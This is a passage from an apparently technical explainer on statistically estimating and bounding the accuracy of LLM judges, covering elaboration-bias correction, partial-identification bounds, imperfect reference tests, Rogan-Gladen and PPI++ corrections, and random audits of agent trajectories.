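Xu and colleagues demonstrated this result on real verdicts by setting *w* to a series of values up to one unit either side of an estimate and refitting the qualities and κ at each value. In all 48 pools of comparisons, from four judges, the log-likelihood of the best fit varied by 0.0000. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but gave no more information about *w*. The algebra guarantees this outcome, and Xu and colleagues say their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. They ran the experiment because people report "debiased" scores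 as if the comparisons had revealed the bias.

### What a debiased score assumes

Software will still return a single value for *w*, because analysts usually add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which values are plausible. The prior used by Xu and colleagues favors small values of quality and taste. With this prior, the model attributes to taste nearly all of the difference in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers. That is correct if elaborate answers are no better on average, but if they are better, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

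For the main experiment, the researchers built answers about the Moon from true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to about half of them, regardless of accuracy. They checked how many of the five best answers appeared in the judge's top five. They also used two existing datasets in which longer answers do tend to rank higher.

| Answers and judge | Share of the best found, uncorrected | Corrected |
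|---|---|---|
| Moon, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Moon, GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The gains on the Moon answers depend on a property the researchers built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers, and correcting for that preference did a little harm. Most of the stronger judges, such as GPT-5.1, found all five of the best answers without correction, although some judged only one or two sets. The Nectar result has a different complication, because GPT-4 supplied the ranking used as truth and may itself reward detail.

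In simulations, the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation between true quality and elaboration rose, and the correction eventually did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful ranged from 0.22 for a weakly biased judge to 0.60 for a strongly biased one, because removing a strong bias helps more. It was also lower when there were few answers. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these values as a threshold. Applying one would also require trusted measures of quality, since an evaluator can't determine the correlation from the comparisons alone.

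### Trusted anchors and paired renderings

One remedy is to obtain trusted verdicts on a few pairs, called anchors, and use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. Xu and colleagues simulated 6,000 such decisions for each number of anchors. With five anchors, the rule allowed a harmful correction in two of the 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, but they had only 60 pools, so the rule could still fail on up to 6% of pools.

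The rule is much worse at switching on corrections that would help, doing so 34% of the time with 10 anchors and 59% with 40. Under the paper's method, the anchors can come from a stronger model instead of people, which is cheaper but makes the correction depend on that model's preferences.

The other remedy changes what the judge compares. The evaluator writes each answer in two styles, terse and elaborate, with the same content, and gives both versions the same *q*. When the judge compares the two versions of one answer, quality cancels and the chance of preferring the elaborate version, shown first, is

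P(judge prefers the elaborate version) = σ(*w* + κ)

Showing the judge both orders separates κ from *w*. In the earlier example, a judge that picks the elaborate version of the same content 73% of the time has a taste of 1. The two different answers must then be equally good, which rules out the other two columns of the table.

Xu and colleagues analyzed the same verdicts with and without the information about which versions belonged together. Without it, the verdicts provided no evidence about *w*. With it, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 across the range of *w* for eight pairs of versions and by 172.7 for 40 pairs. A difference of 10.8 means that the best value in the range makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst. Because the pairing information makes *w* identifiable, more comparisons now help to estimate it.

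The paired design still assumes that both versions are equally good. The empty clauses in the Moon answers were written to make that true. In ordinary use, elaboration might include an example that helps the reader, and the judge would be right to reward it. The design would then measure how strongly the judge responds to elaboration, but not how much of that response is bias. It also assumes that the judge rewards elaboration equally in every answer, so a judge that rewards it only on difficult topics would need a separate *w* for those topics.

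## Setting bounds when independence cannot be defended

Many explanations can fit the same verdicts, so correcting a judge's bias toward long answers and estimating accuracy from agreement both require an assumption that picks one. An evaluator who cannot defend that assumption can instead report the full range of estimates that weaker, more believable assumptions allow.

Manski and Molinari (2020) argued for this approach early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Several research groups had published precise estimates of how many people the virus had infected, but these relied on different assumptions and none had won general acceptance. Manski and Molinari thought it misguided to report a single number under assumptions that nobody could justify well. A stronger assumption narrows the range but is more likely to be false, so the conclusion becomes less credible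 as it becomes more precise. They preferred to start from assumptions that most experts would accept.

### Turning assumptions into a calculation

Chen and colleagues set up the calculation as a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which a computer finds the smallest and largest values of a weighted sum, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. For the running example, the steps are as follows:

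1. List the unknowns. Each of the eight verdict patterns *y* may contain acceptable and unacceptable answers. Write *h*₁(*y*) for the share of all answers that have pattern *y* and are acceptable, and *h*₀(*y*) for the share that have it and are unacceptable. This gives 16 unknowns.
2. Enter the data. For every pattern, *h*₁(*y*) + *h*₀(*y*) must equal the observed share *p*(*y*), and neither part can be negative.
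3. Write each assumption as a linear constraint on the unknowns.
4. Minimise the quantity of interest, then maximise it.

Every value between the minimum and the maximum is also possible, so the two limits are sharp. Most of the assumptions an evaluator might want to make are easy to translate:

| Assumption | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 is wrong on at most 10% of the answers | The shares on which judge 1 is wrong sum to at most 0.1 |
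| Judge 1's sensitivity is at least 0.9 | Share acceptable and accepted by judge 1 ≥ 0.9 × share acceptable |
| At least 95% of the answers that all three judges accept are acceptable | *h*₁(yes, yes, yes) ≥ 0.95 × 0.255 |
| Errors are conditionally independent | Not linear, because it multiplies unknowns together |

Sensitivity is a ratio, but multiplying both sides of a constraint on it by the prevalence makes the constraint linear. To bound a ratio such as judge 2's sensitivity, the evaluator can fix the prevalence at a trial value, solve the problem, and repeat for other values.

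Assumptions about particular verdict patterns can bound the prevalence even if nothing is known about individual judges. Suppose that at least 95% of unanimous acceptances and at least 95% of unanimous rejections are right. All three judges accept 255 answers and reject another 255, so at least 24.2% of the 1,000 answers are acceptable and at least 24.2% are not. The prevalence of acceptable answers is therefore between 24.2% and 75.8%.

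### One trusted judge

Suppose the evaluator knows only that judge 1 is wrong on at most 10% of the 1,000 answers. Judges 1 and 2 disagree on 260 answers, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. Judge 1 is wrong on at most 100 of those 260, so judge 2 is wrong on at least 160, or 16% of all the answers.

Judge 2's error rate is highest if judge 1 is right, and judge 2 wrong, on all of the 26% of answers where the two disagree. Judge 1's errors, up to 10% of the answers, then fall where the two agree, so judge 2 is wrong on those as well. Judge 2's error rate is therefore at most 36%. Judge 3 disagrees with judge 1 on 34% of the answers, so by the same reasoning its error rate is between 24% and 44%.

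The same subtraction and addition work for any limit on judge 1's errors:

| Judge 1's error rate is at most | Judge 2's error rate | Judge 3's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24–28% | 32–36% |
| 4% | 22–30% | 30–38% |
| 10% | 16–36% | 24–44% |
| 13% | 13–39% | 21–47% |

If judge 1's error rate is below 13%, judge 1 must be more accurate than both of the others. We can rank judge 2 above judge 3 only if judge 1's error rate is below 4%. If it is 10%, judge 3 could be more accurate than judge 2 by 12 points.

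Trusting judge 1 also narrows the possible range of the whole panel's average accuracy. Without any assumption, that average could be anywhere from 16.3% to 83.7%. If judge 1 is wrong on at most 10% of the answers, it is between 70% and 83.3%. This assumption also rules out the shared-error world, in which every judge was wrong on 30% of the answers, and it requires no claim about how the judges' errors are related.

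### When some of the data are wrong

Economists developed bounds of this kind for surveys and other records that contain mistakes. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, supposed that the analyst knows only an upper limit λ on the share of records that are wrong. They published the work in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. If a share *Q* of the records have some property, the true share must lie within these limits, cut off at 0 and 1:

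- from *Q* − λ to *Q* + λ if the errors can fall anywhere, which they call corrupted sampling
- from (*Q* − λ)/(1 − λ) to *Q*/(1 − λ) if errors strike records regardless of their true values, which they call contaminated sampling

Judge 1 accepts half the answers. If at most 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the prevalence of acceptable answers is between 40% and 60% under corrupted sampling and between 44.4% and 55.6% under contaminated sampling. The range is wider under corrupted sampling because all the mistakes could be false alarms, or all could be misses. Corrupted sampling is usually the safer assumption for a judge, since a judge that is too lenient makes most of its mistakes on unacceptable answers.

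Horowitz and Manski also define an "identification breakdown" point, the error rate at which a limit reaches the end of the possible range. For a share *Q*, it is the smaller of *Q* and 1 − *Q*, so it is low for rare events. If a judge flags 2% of a system's outputs as harmful and could be wrong on up to 2% of all outputs, the true rate of harm is between 0% and 4%, so 98% accuracy is not enough to establish that any of the outputs were harmful.

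An evaluator may know much more about how a judge goes wrong than a single limit on the error rate can express. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, uses the full table of misclassification probabilities, which gives the chance of each recorded value for each true value. The observed shares are weighted sums of the entries in this table, and an evaluator can express prior knowledge as restrictions on the entries. Molinari used the method to study what types of pension plan people had, based on survey answers that could be wrong.

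Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and labels 20% of the pairs as ties. Suppose the evaluator also knows that the judge never labels a pair as a tie when one answer is better, and that it detects at least half of the real ties. Then all the recorded ties are real, and the ties the judge missed make up at most another 20% of the pairs. So between 20% and 40% of the pairs are real ties, whatever other errors the judge makes.

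### Bounds from minimum sensitivity and specificity

For yes/no verdicts, Chen and colleagues use a minimum sensitivity *a* and a minimum specificity *b*, both taken from labelled data or other outside evidence. Let *w* be the share of items the judge marks yes, and θ the prevalence.

1. The judge says yes to at least a share *a* of the positive items. These yes verdicts cannot outnumber all its yes verdicts, so *a*θ ≤ *w* and θ ≤ *w*/*a*.
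2. The judge says no to at least a share *b* of the negative items, so *b*(1 − θ) ≤ 1 − *w*. Rearranging gives θ ≥ (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*.

Therefore

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *w*/*a*

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1 if necessary. For a single yes/no judge, these bounds are sharp. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1 − λ, they are the same as the bounds for contaminated sampling, because errors that strike at random leave at least a share 1 − λ of each class correct. If several judges have known minimums, θ must satisfy every judge's bounds, even if the judges make the same mistakes.

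Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 items that three language models had classified as toxic or not. Experts had determined the correct labels, and 65.0% of the items were toxic. The models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the arithmetic is the same for any judge.

| Model | Share called toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
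| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497–0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391–0.730 |
| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156–0.789 |

GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so the weaker models do not narrow it. The full linear programme, which also uses how often each pattern of verdicts occurred, gave the same range, 0.497 to 0.707, with agreement to four decimal places.

These sensitivities and specificities are estimates from a sample. When the researchers replaced them with lower bounds that hold for all three models at once with 95% confidence, the range widened to 0.468–0.744. They call this version honest calibration, but acknowledge that it still isn't fully honest, because the error rates and the share of yes verdicts come from the same 1,000 items. For the same reason, both ranges were certain to contain 0.650, so the example shows how wide the bounds are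 but doesn't test whether they hold on new data.

An evaluator could also treat GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity as exact instead of as minimums. The prevalence would then be (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/(0.795 + 0.871 − 1), or 0.650. Treating them as minimums gives a range instead of a single value, but this weaker assumption is easier to defend on a new set of items. Both assumptions would fail if GPT-4 did worse on those items.

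### What vote counts leave out

The bounds would have been much wider if the researchers had kept only the number of "toxic" votes for each item. Vote counts give the models' average yes rate, 0.439, but not each model's rate. The evaluator must then use the models' average sensitivity (0.601) and average specificity (0.861), which widens the range to 0.348 to 0.731. With honest calibration, the range is 0.308 to 0.788.

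A count of two toxic votes doesn't show which models cast them, which matters here because GPT-4 was by far the most accurate. On 25.0% of the items, the two votes came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and on 1.0% they came from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. A larger set of 28,194 items had only vote counts. The bounds there were 0.554 and 1, so the data gave no informative upper limit.

Averages similarly discard information when a judge gives graded scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that answered each question five times and scored each item by its share of yes answers. The average score was 0.568. If positive items average at least 0.7 and negative items at most 0.3, the formula gives a prevalence between 0.383 and 0.812. At the upper limit, 18.8% of items would be negative and all of them would have to score zero, but only 11.8% of items did. Using the full distribution of scores narrowed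 the range to 0.479 to 0.784, which includes the true prevalence of 0.65.

### Measuring a judge against an imperfect reference

Evaluators often score a new judge against an older judge or a human panel that also makes mistakes. Medical researchers do the same when they compare a new test with an established one. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives sharp bounds on the new test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference test's error rates are known. The bounds require no assumption about how the two tests' errors are related.

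In one of the paper's examples, the reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 people, 450 test positive on both tests, 450 test negative on both, 50 test positive only on the new test, and 50 test positive only on the reference. The new test therefore agrees with the reference for 90% of the people who test positive on the reference and 90% of those who test negative on it.

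1. The reference is positive for 500 people. Given its error rates, exactly 500 people must be ill. The reference detects 450 of them, misses 50, and gives 50 healthy people a positive result.
2. In the best case, the new test is right whenever the two disagree. It then detects all 500 ill people and clears all 500 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%.
3. In the worst case, the new test is wrong whenever they disagree. It then detects only 400 ill people and clears only 400 healthy ones, so both figures are 80%.

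The true sensitivity and specificity can be anywhere between these extremes, but they must rise and fall together because the new test's total number of positive results is fixed. A new test can therefore be better than its reference, but a study that treats the reference as perfect can never show this.

Obradović then assumes a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference misclassifies someone, the new test is at least as likely as not to make the same mistake. If this holds for ill people, the new test can detect at most 25 of the 50 that the reference missed, and its maximum sensitivity falls to 95%. If it also holds for healthy people, the maximum for both figures is 90%. Evaluators could often defend a similar assumption for two language models, since a fluent but wrong answer that misleads one may well mislead the other.

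The paper applies the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. The manufacturer had compared it with a laboratory test (PCR) in 460 people with recent symptoms. PCR was positive for 117 of them, and the rapid test detected 99 of those 117, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. But PCR also misses infections, often because the swab picked up no virus. Based on earlier studies, Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The 117 positives then imply 130 infections, 13 of which PCR missed.

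The rapid test was positive for only five people who had tested negative by PCR, so it detected between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections. Its true sensitivity was therefore between 76% and 80%, and its false negative rate was between 20% and 23.9%. Treating PCR as perfect gives a false negative rate of 15.4%, which is below these bounds and therefore impossible under the paper's assumptions.

The tendency to wrongly agree made no difference for these people, because the rapid test had too few extra positives for the limit to matter. In a second study of 877 people without symptoms, it lowered the maximum sensitivity from 71.2% to 66.9% and left the minimum at 61.9%.

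All these figures assume that PCR detects 90% of infections. Obradović recommends that evaluators who are unsure of this value calculate the bounds for every plausible value and report all the results together. For example, if PCR detected only 80% of infections, the first study's bounds on the rapid test's sensitivity would be 67.7% and 71.1%.

### When no solution exists

If no answer key satisfies all the constraints and the observed shares are exact, at least one assumption must be false. For instance, the three judges in the running example cannot all have error rates of 10% or less, because judges 2 and 3 disagree on 38% of the answers.

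Applying minimum sensitivities and specificities from old data to new data can produce the same kind of contradiction. Suppose two judges each had a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.9 in earlier tests. On a new set of items, one answers yes on 50% and the other on 80%. The first judge's bounds put the prevalence between 0.444 and 0.556, and the second's put it between 0.778 and 0.889. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one judge's sensitivity or specificity has fallen below 0.9, though the calculation doesn't show which judge's.

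A single yes/no judge can never trigger this alarm. The lower bound, (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*, is never above the judge's yes rate *w*, and the upper bound, *w*/*a*, is never below it, so a prevalence of *w* always satisfies both. An exact claim is easier to refute. If a judge's specificity is exactly 0.9 and its sensitivity is above 0.1, it must answer yes to at least 10% of any set of items, so a yes rate of 5% would disprove the claim.

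Graded scores can also show a failure that does not appear in the average. Suppose a model answers yes in exactly half the repetitions of every question. It cannot average 0.7 on positive items and 0.3 on negative ones, so the full calculation has no solution. The formula that uses only the average score would still return an unremarkable range of 0.286 to 0.714.

With a sample, the evaluator must allow for chance. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest change in the observed shares that would satisfy the constraints, then compare it with a margin for sampling error. For eight patterns and 1,000 items, their simplest margin is 5.4 percentage points per pattern, which is very cautious. Suppose someone claims that judges 2 and 3 each err on at most 15% of a larger set of answers, from which the 1,000 are a random sample. The claim limits their disagreement to 30%. The observed rate is 38%,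 but changing each pattern's share by 2 points would bring it down to 30%, so this test would not reject the claim. A test designed for this specific claim would reject it, because the margin for the disagreement rate is only about 3 points.

### Varying an assumption by degrees

Analysts often check an estimate by replacing one strong assumption with another and seeing whether the result changes. Manski and Molinari object that the alternatives may all be unrealistic, in which case agreement among their results means little. Molinari describes a second kind of sensitivity analysis, in which analysts start from a complete model and report the range of results as they relax its most doubtful assumptions.

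An evaluator can relax independence in this way. The agreement equations from the three-judge calculation contain a term *s* for each pair, the share of answers on which both are wrong beyond what chance would produce. Keeping the assumptions that errors are unrelated to the label and that the judges beat chance, judge 1's accuracy is

½ + ½ √((0.48 − 4*s*₁₂)(0.32 − 4*s*₁₃) / (0.24 − 4*s*₂₃))

The table lets each *s* term range from zero, its value under independence, up to a limit.

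| Limit on extra shared errors for each pair | Judge 1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 10 in 1,000 answers | 85.8–93.8% |
| 20 in 1,000 answers | 81.6–99.0% |
| 30 in 1,000 answers | 77.4–100% |

The estimate of 90% is fragile, but the claim that judge 1 is more accurate than judge 2 holds for any limit below 20 extra shared errors. For judges with accuracies of 90% and 80%, 20 extra shared errors amount to an error correlation of about 0.17. The nine language models in Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39, so an evaluator would need a good reason to set the limit that low.

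The evaluator can also start with no assumption, then add one and gradually strengthen it. In the running example, answers get 1.5 yes votes on average. Suppose acceptable answers average at least 1.5 + ε votes and unacceptable ones at most 1.5 − ε. Chen and colleagues give a formula that bounds prevalence using only the average number of votes. Here the lower bound is ε/(ε + 1.5) and the upper bound is 1.5/(1.5 + ε). The linear programme also uses the number of answers that got three, two, one and no yes votes.

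| ε | Formula | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 0.25 | 14.3–85.7% | 14.3–85.7% |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| 0.75 | 33.3–66.7% | 39.6–60.4% |
| 1 | 40–60% | 49.7–50.3% |
| More than 1.01 | Still gives a range | No solution |

With ε = 1, a prevalence of 40% would require 400 answers with three yes votes, but there are only 255. Unlike the formula, the linear programme accounts for this limit.

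The narrow range at ε = 1 is misleading because it appears just before the assumption becomes impossible. If the true ε is 0.5, an evaluator who assumes 1 gets a precise answer that may be wrong by 25 points. Reporting the whole table protects readers from this mistake, because they can find the row for the ε they believe and see how quickly the conclusion changes around it.

Some assumptions barely narrow the bounds, and calculating their effect first can avoid an argument about whether they are true. Manski and Molinari added a guess by Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, that 25 to 50% of infected people had no symptoms. For Italy, this raised the lower limit on the infection rate from 0.3% to 0.4% and left the upper limit at 51%.

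### Wide bounds that settle a question

Whether bounds are useful depends on the decision. Suppose the evaluator will replace any judge with an error rate above 20%. If judge 1 errs on at most 10% of the answers, judge 3's error rate is between 24% and 44%, so the evaluator should replace judge 3 even without knowing the exact rate. Judge 2's range, 16% to 36%, is just as wide but includes 20%, so the evaluator can't tell whether to replace judge 2.

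The Italian data show that a range covering half the scale can still refute a published number. By April 6, 2020, Italy had tested about 1.2% of its population, and 18.4% of the tests were positive. Without any assumption about untested people, the limits on the infection rate were at least 98.8 percentage points apart. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always right, that 10 to 40% of the people who tested negative were infected, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The last assumption was credible because testing usually required symptoms or contact with a known case.

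At most 18.4% + 0.4 × 81.6% = 51% of the tested people were then infected, so the same upper limit applied to the whole population. The lower limit of 0.3% counted only infections among the tested, but it was still higher than the rate of confirmed infections. The fatality rate among everyone infected therefore had to be lower than the 12.5% reported among confirmed cases, and was at most 8.6%.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed limits on how strongly infection affected a person's odds of getting a test, which gave useful bounds in the other direction. Even under Stoye's weakest assumptions, Italy's fatality rate was well above influenza's by mid-April, contrary to some commentators' speculation that the virus was no deadlier than influenza.

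An infection rate between 0.3% and 51% is compatible with very different epidemics, so many other questions remained open. Manski and Molinari saw no credible assumption that would narrow the range much further. They called instead for tests on random samples of the population and better measurements of how often a negative result was wrong.

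## How many labels are needed and what they settle

Manski and Molinari wanted to test random samples of people so that who got a test would not depend on symptoms. Labels are also most useful when the items to label are chosen at random. A judge's accuracy on a random sample of labelled answers estimates its accuracy on the whole set, whatever the pattern of its errors and even if other judges share them.

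### A random audit

Suppose the evaluator of the three judges draws 100 answers at random from the larger set and labels them, and judge 1 is right on 90. The exact 95% binomial interval for its accuracy is 82.4% to 95.1%. A judge with an accuracy of 82.4% would have a 2.5% chance of getting 90 or more right, and one with an accuracy of 95.1% would have a 2.5% chance of getting 90 or fewer right. With 1,000 labels and 900 right verdicts, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%, about a third as wide.

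Even the wider interval rules out the shared-error world, in which judge 1 was right on only 70% of the answers. The same 100 labels can also be used to measure the accuracy of judges 2 and 3.

Labels would help most on the 490 answers where the panel's verdicts split. The majority is right on 81% of these answers in the independent world and 16% in the shared-error world. To choose between just these two worlds, the evaluator could label ten split answers and pick the independent world if the majority was right on at least five. This rule would pick the wrong world less than 2% of the time.

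An evaluator can find out which of two judges is more accurate by labeling only the items where they disagree, because on any other yes/no item both are right or both are wrong. Judges 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of the answers. If judge 1 is right on a share *q* of those, its lead in accuracy is 0.26 × (2*q* − 1). If the true lead is 10 points, a hundred labels from the disagreements would measure it to within about 5 points, compared with about 10 points for a hundred labels from the whole set.

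Labeling only the cases where the judges disagree does not reveal mistakes that they all share. To measure accuracy, the evaluator must also label some of the cases where they all agree, then weight the accuracy of each group by its share of the set.

### Correcting a judge's score

Evaluators more often want to know the accuracy of a model whose answers a judge has marked right or wrong. The model's accuracy is then the prevalence θ of right answers, and the judge's errors distort it. If a calibration sample (a set of labelled answers) gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator can undo the distortion. Write *w* for the share of answers that the judge accepts. Then

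θ = (*w* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. The denominator is the quantity *b* from the three-judge calculation. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 62% of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is 0.42/0.7, or 60%.

A much weaker judge, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, would give the same estimate of 60% if it accepted 56% of the answers, because the formula gives 0.06/0.1. But if each judge's specificity is really 3 points lower than the evaluator thinks, the estimate should have been 58% with the first judge and 43% with the second. Errors of 3 points are hard to avoid, because 100 labelled wrong answers measure a specificity near 0.5 only to within about 10 points.

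*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which Mistral Large judged answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B to law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral accepted 72% of the answers, but only 33% were right. Its *b* on these answers was 0.14. Correcting the score with error rates measured on about 370 labelled Gemma answers gave an estimate of 2%, with an interval from 0% to 38%, which is too wide to be of much use.

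Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to use the same labels. The version called PPI++ starts from the model's accuracy on the labelled answers and adjusts it:

θ = labelled accuracy + λ × (*w* on all answers − *w* on labelled answers)

Suppose 58% of the labelled answers are right, and the judge accepts 60% of the labelled answers but 62% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample then looks slightly harder than average, so the estimate should rise. The method multiplies the two-point gap by λ, which it chooses to minimise the variance of the estimate. For the first judge above, λ is about 0.71, which raises the estimate to 59.4%. As *b* approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the accuracy on the labelled sample. A useless judge therefore leaves the evaluator with an estimate from a small sample, whereas it makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate meaningless.

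### Borrowing error rates from another model

To collect fewer labels, an evaluator might measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the next model. PPI++ does not allow this, but the Rogan-Gladen formula does if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers.

Fiedler tested this on 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning, and a judge decided whether it led to the correct answer without seeing the final choice. A random third of the questions served as the calibration sample. On the rest, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead when Mistral Large was the judge:

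| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the second row | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |
| True lead | 4.8 | |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma made the raw comparison worse because, when two models share the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference and the corrected lead is the raw lead divided by *b*. Here, the corrected lead is −12.7/0.38, or about −33. As long as *b* is positive, a shared correction can't reverse a wrong ranking and only makes it look more decisive.

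PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and neither of its intervals in the table includes 4.8. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labels for Gemma. These results all came from a single random split, so the labelled third may have been unrepresentative by chance.

Fiedler recommends reporting *b* for each model, and the difference between the two values, as warning signs. The difference was clear in biology, but a small difference is weak evidence that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, and the difference in *b* was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Checking the difference also requires labels for both models, which cancels much of the reduction in labeling that sharing was meant to provide.

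### Errors that depend on what the agent did

A judge can have different error rates for two models even if it treats identical work identically. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; released November 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The judge reads the whole record of steps, called a trajectory. The paper cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognized between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the trajectories, and between 18% and 48% on the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, because longer tasks may differ in other ways.

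This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that a judge correctly labels 90% of successes with short trajectories and 40% of those with long ones, and that its specificity is always 0.9. Half the successes in the calibration sample have short trajectories, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.65.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Share of successes that are long | 80% | 20% |
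| Judge's sensitivity for this agent | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of attempts the judge accepts | 34% | 45% |
| Corrected success rate | 44% | 64% |

Agent A is better, but the correction puts it 20 points behind. In general, if an agent's sensitivity and specificity differ from the calibration values by Δ*Se* and Δ*Sp*, Ameur and colleagues show that the corrected rate converges to the true rate θ plus

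(θ · Δ*Se* − (1 − θ) · Δ*Sp*) / *b*

where *b* comes from the calibration sample. Larger samples do not remove this bias. Nor does asking the judge several times and taking the majority, because repetition makes it more consistent on each trajectory, including those it usually gets wrong.

The researchers then simulated four agents and gave the correction the calibration population's exact error rates. The correction's largest bias was 24.5 points, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Because the benchmark was partly synthetic, these figures show how badly the correction can fail but don't measure how often it fails in practice.

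Measuring error rates separately for each kind of trajectory solves the problem in principle but needs many labels. Another simulation sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the kinds with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures covered only 21% of the new agent's attempts. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. For kinds without enough labels, the evaluator can bound the overall success rate by assuming first that none of those attempts succeeded, then that all of them did. In one example, the bounds were 44.5% and 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%.

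A random audit of the new agent's own attempts did much better. It works in three steps:

1. Use the judge's verdict and the trajectory to predict the chance that each attempt succeeded.
2. Label a random sample of attempts, with known probabilities of selection.
3. For each labelled attempt, take the label minus the prediction and divide by the probability of selection. Add these amounts to the sum of all the predictions, then divide by the number of attempts.

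If the predictions average 70% and turn out 8 points too high on a uniform random sample, the estimate is 62%. Bad predictions make this estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as no attempt's own label went into its prediction. In the four-agent simulation, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points and the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time. In the 48-kind simulation, labelling 12% of the attempts gave an average error of about 2 points.

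Labeling uncertain attempts more often than obvious ones gained little. A uniform sample had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal sampling plan, and learning that plan from a pilot sample removed almost none of that extra variance with 20,000 attempts.

How the evaluator reads the results matters more. An evaluator who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt, ready to stop when it looks decisive, has many chances to be misled. In simulated audits of up to 3,000 attempts, every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. Related tasks also provide less information than unrelated ones. When each software repository supplied ten tasks, treating the tasks as independent showed a false difference among eight equally good systems in 19% of simulations.

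### Certifying a failure rate

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit *L*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for this from a few human labels and many judge verdicts. Failure counts as the positive label here, so sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge flags. If the model failed exactly at the limit, the judge would flag a share

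(1 − specificity) + *b* · *L*

of its answers. The model passes only if the observed share is below this figure by a margin that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the evaluator has 400 labelled answers, 20 of them failures. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 19 of the 380 good answers, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.95. If the model's failure rate were exactly 10%, the judge would flag about 13.5% of its answers. With 10,000 further verdicts and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is 2.1 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 11.4%. That cutoff corresponds to a true failure rate of about 7.6%. A test that used only the 400 labels would pass the model if fewer than 7.5% of them were failures, so the 10,000 verdicts from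 a fairly good judge add almost nothing. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would correspond to a failure rate of 9.3%.

Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the judge improves the test only if

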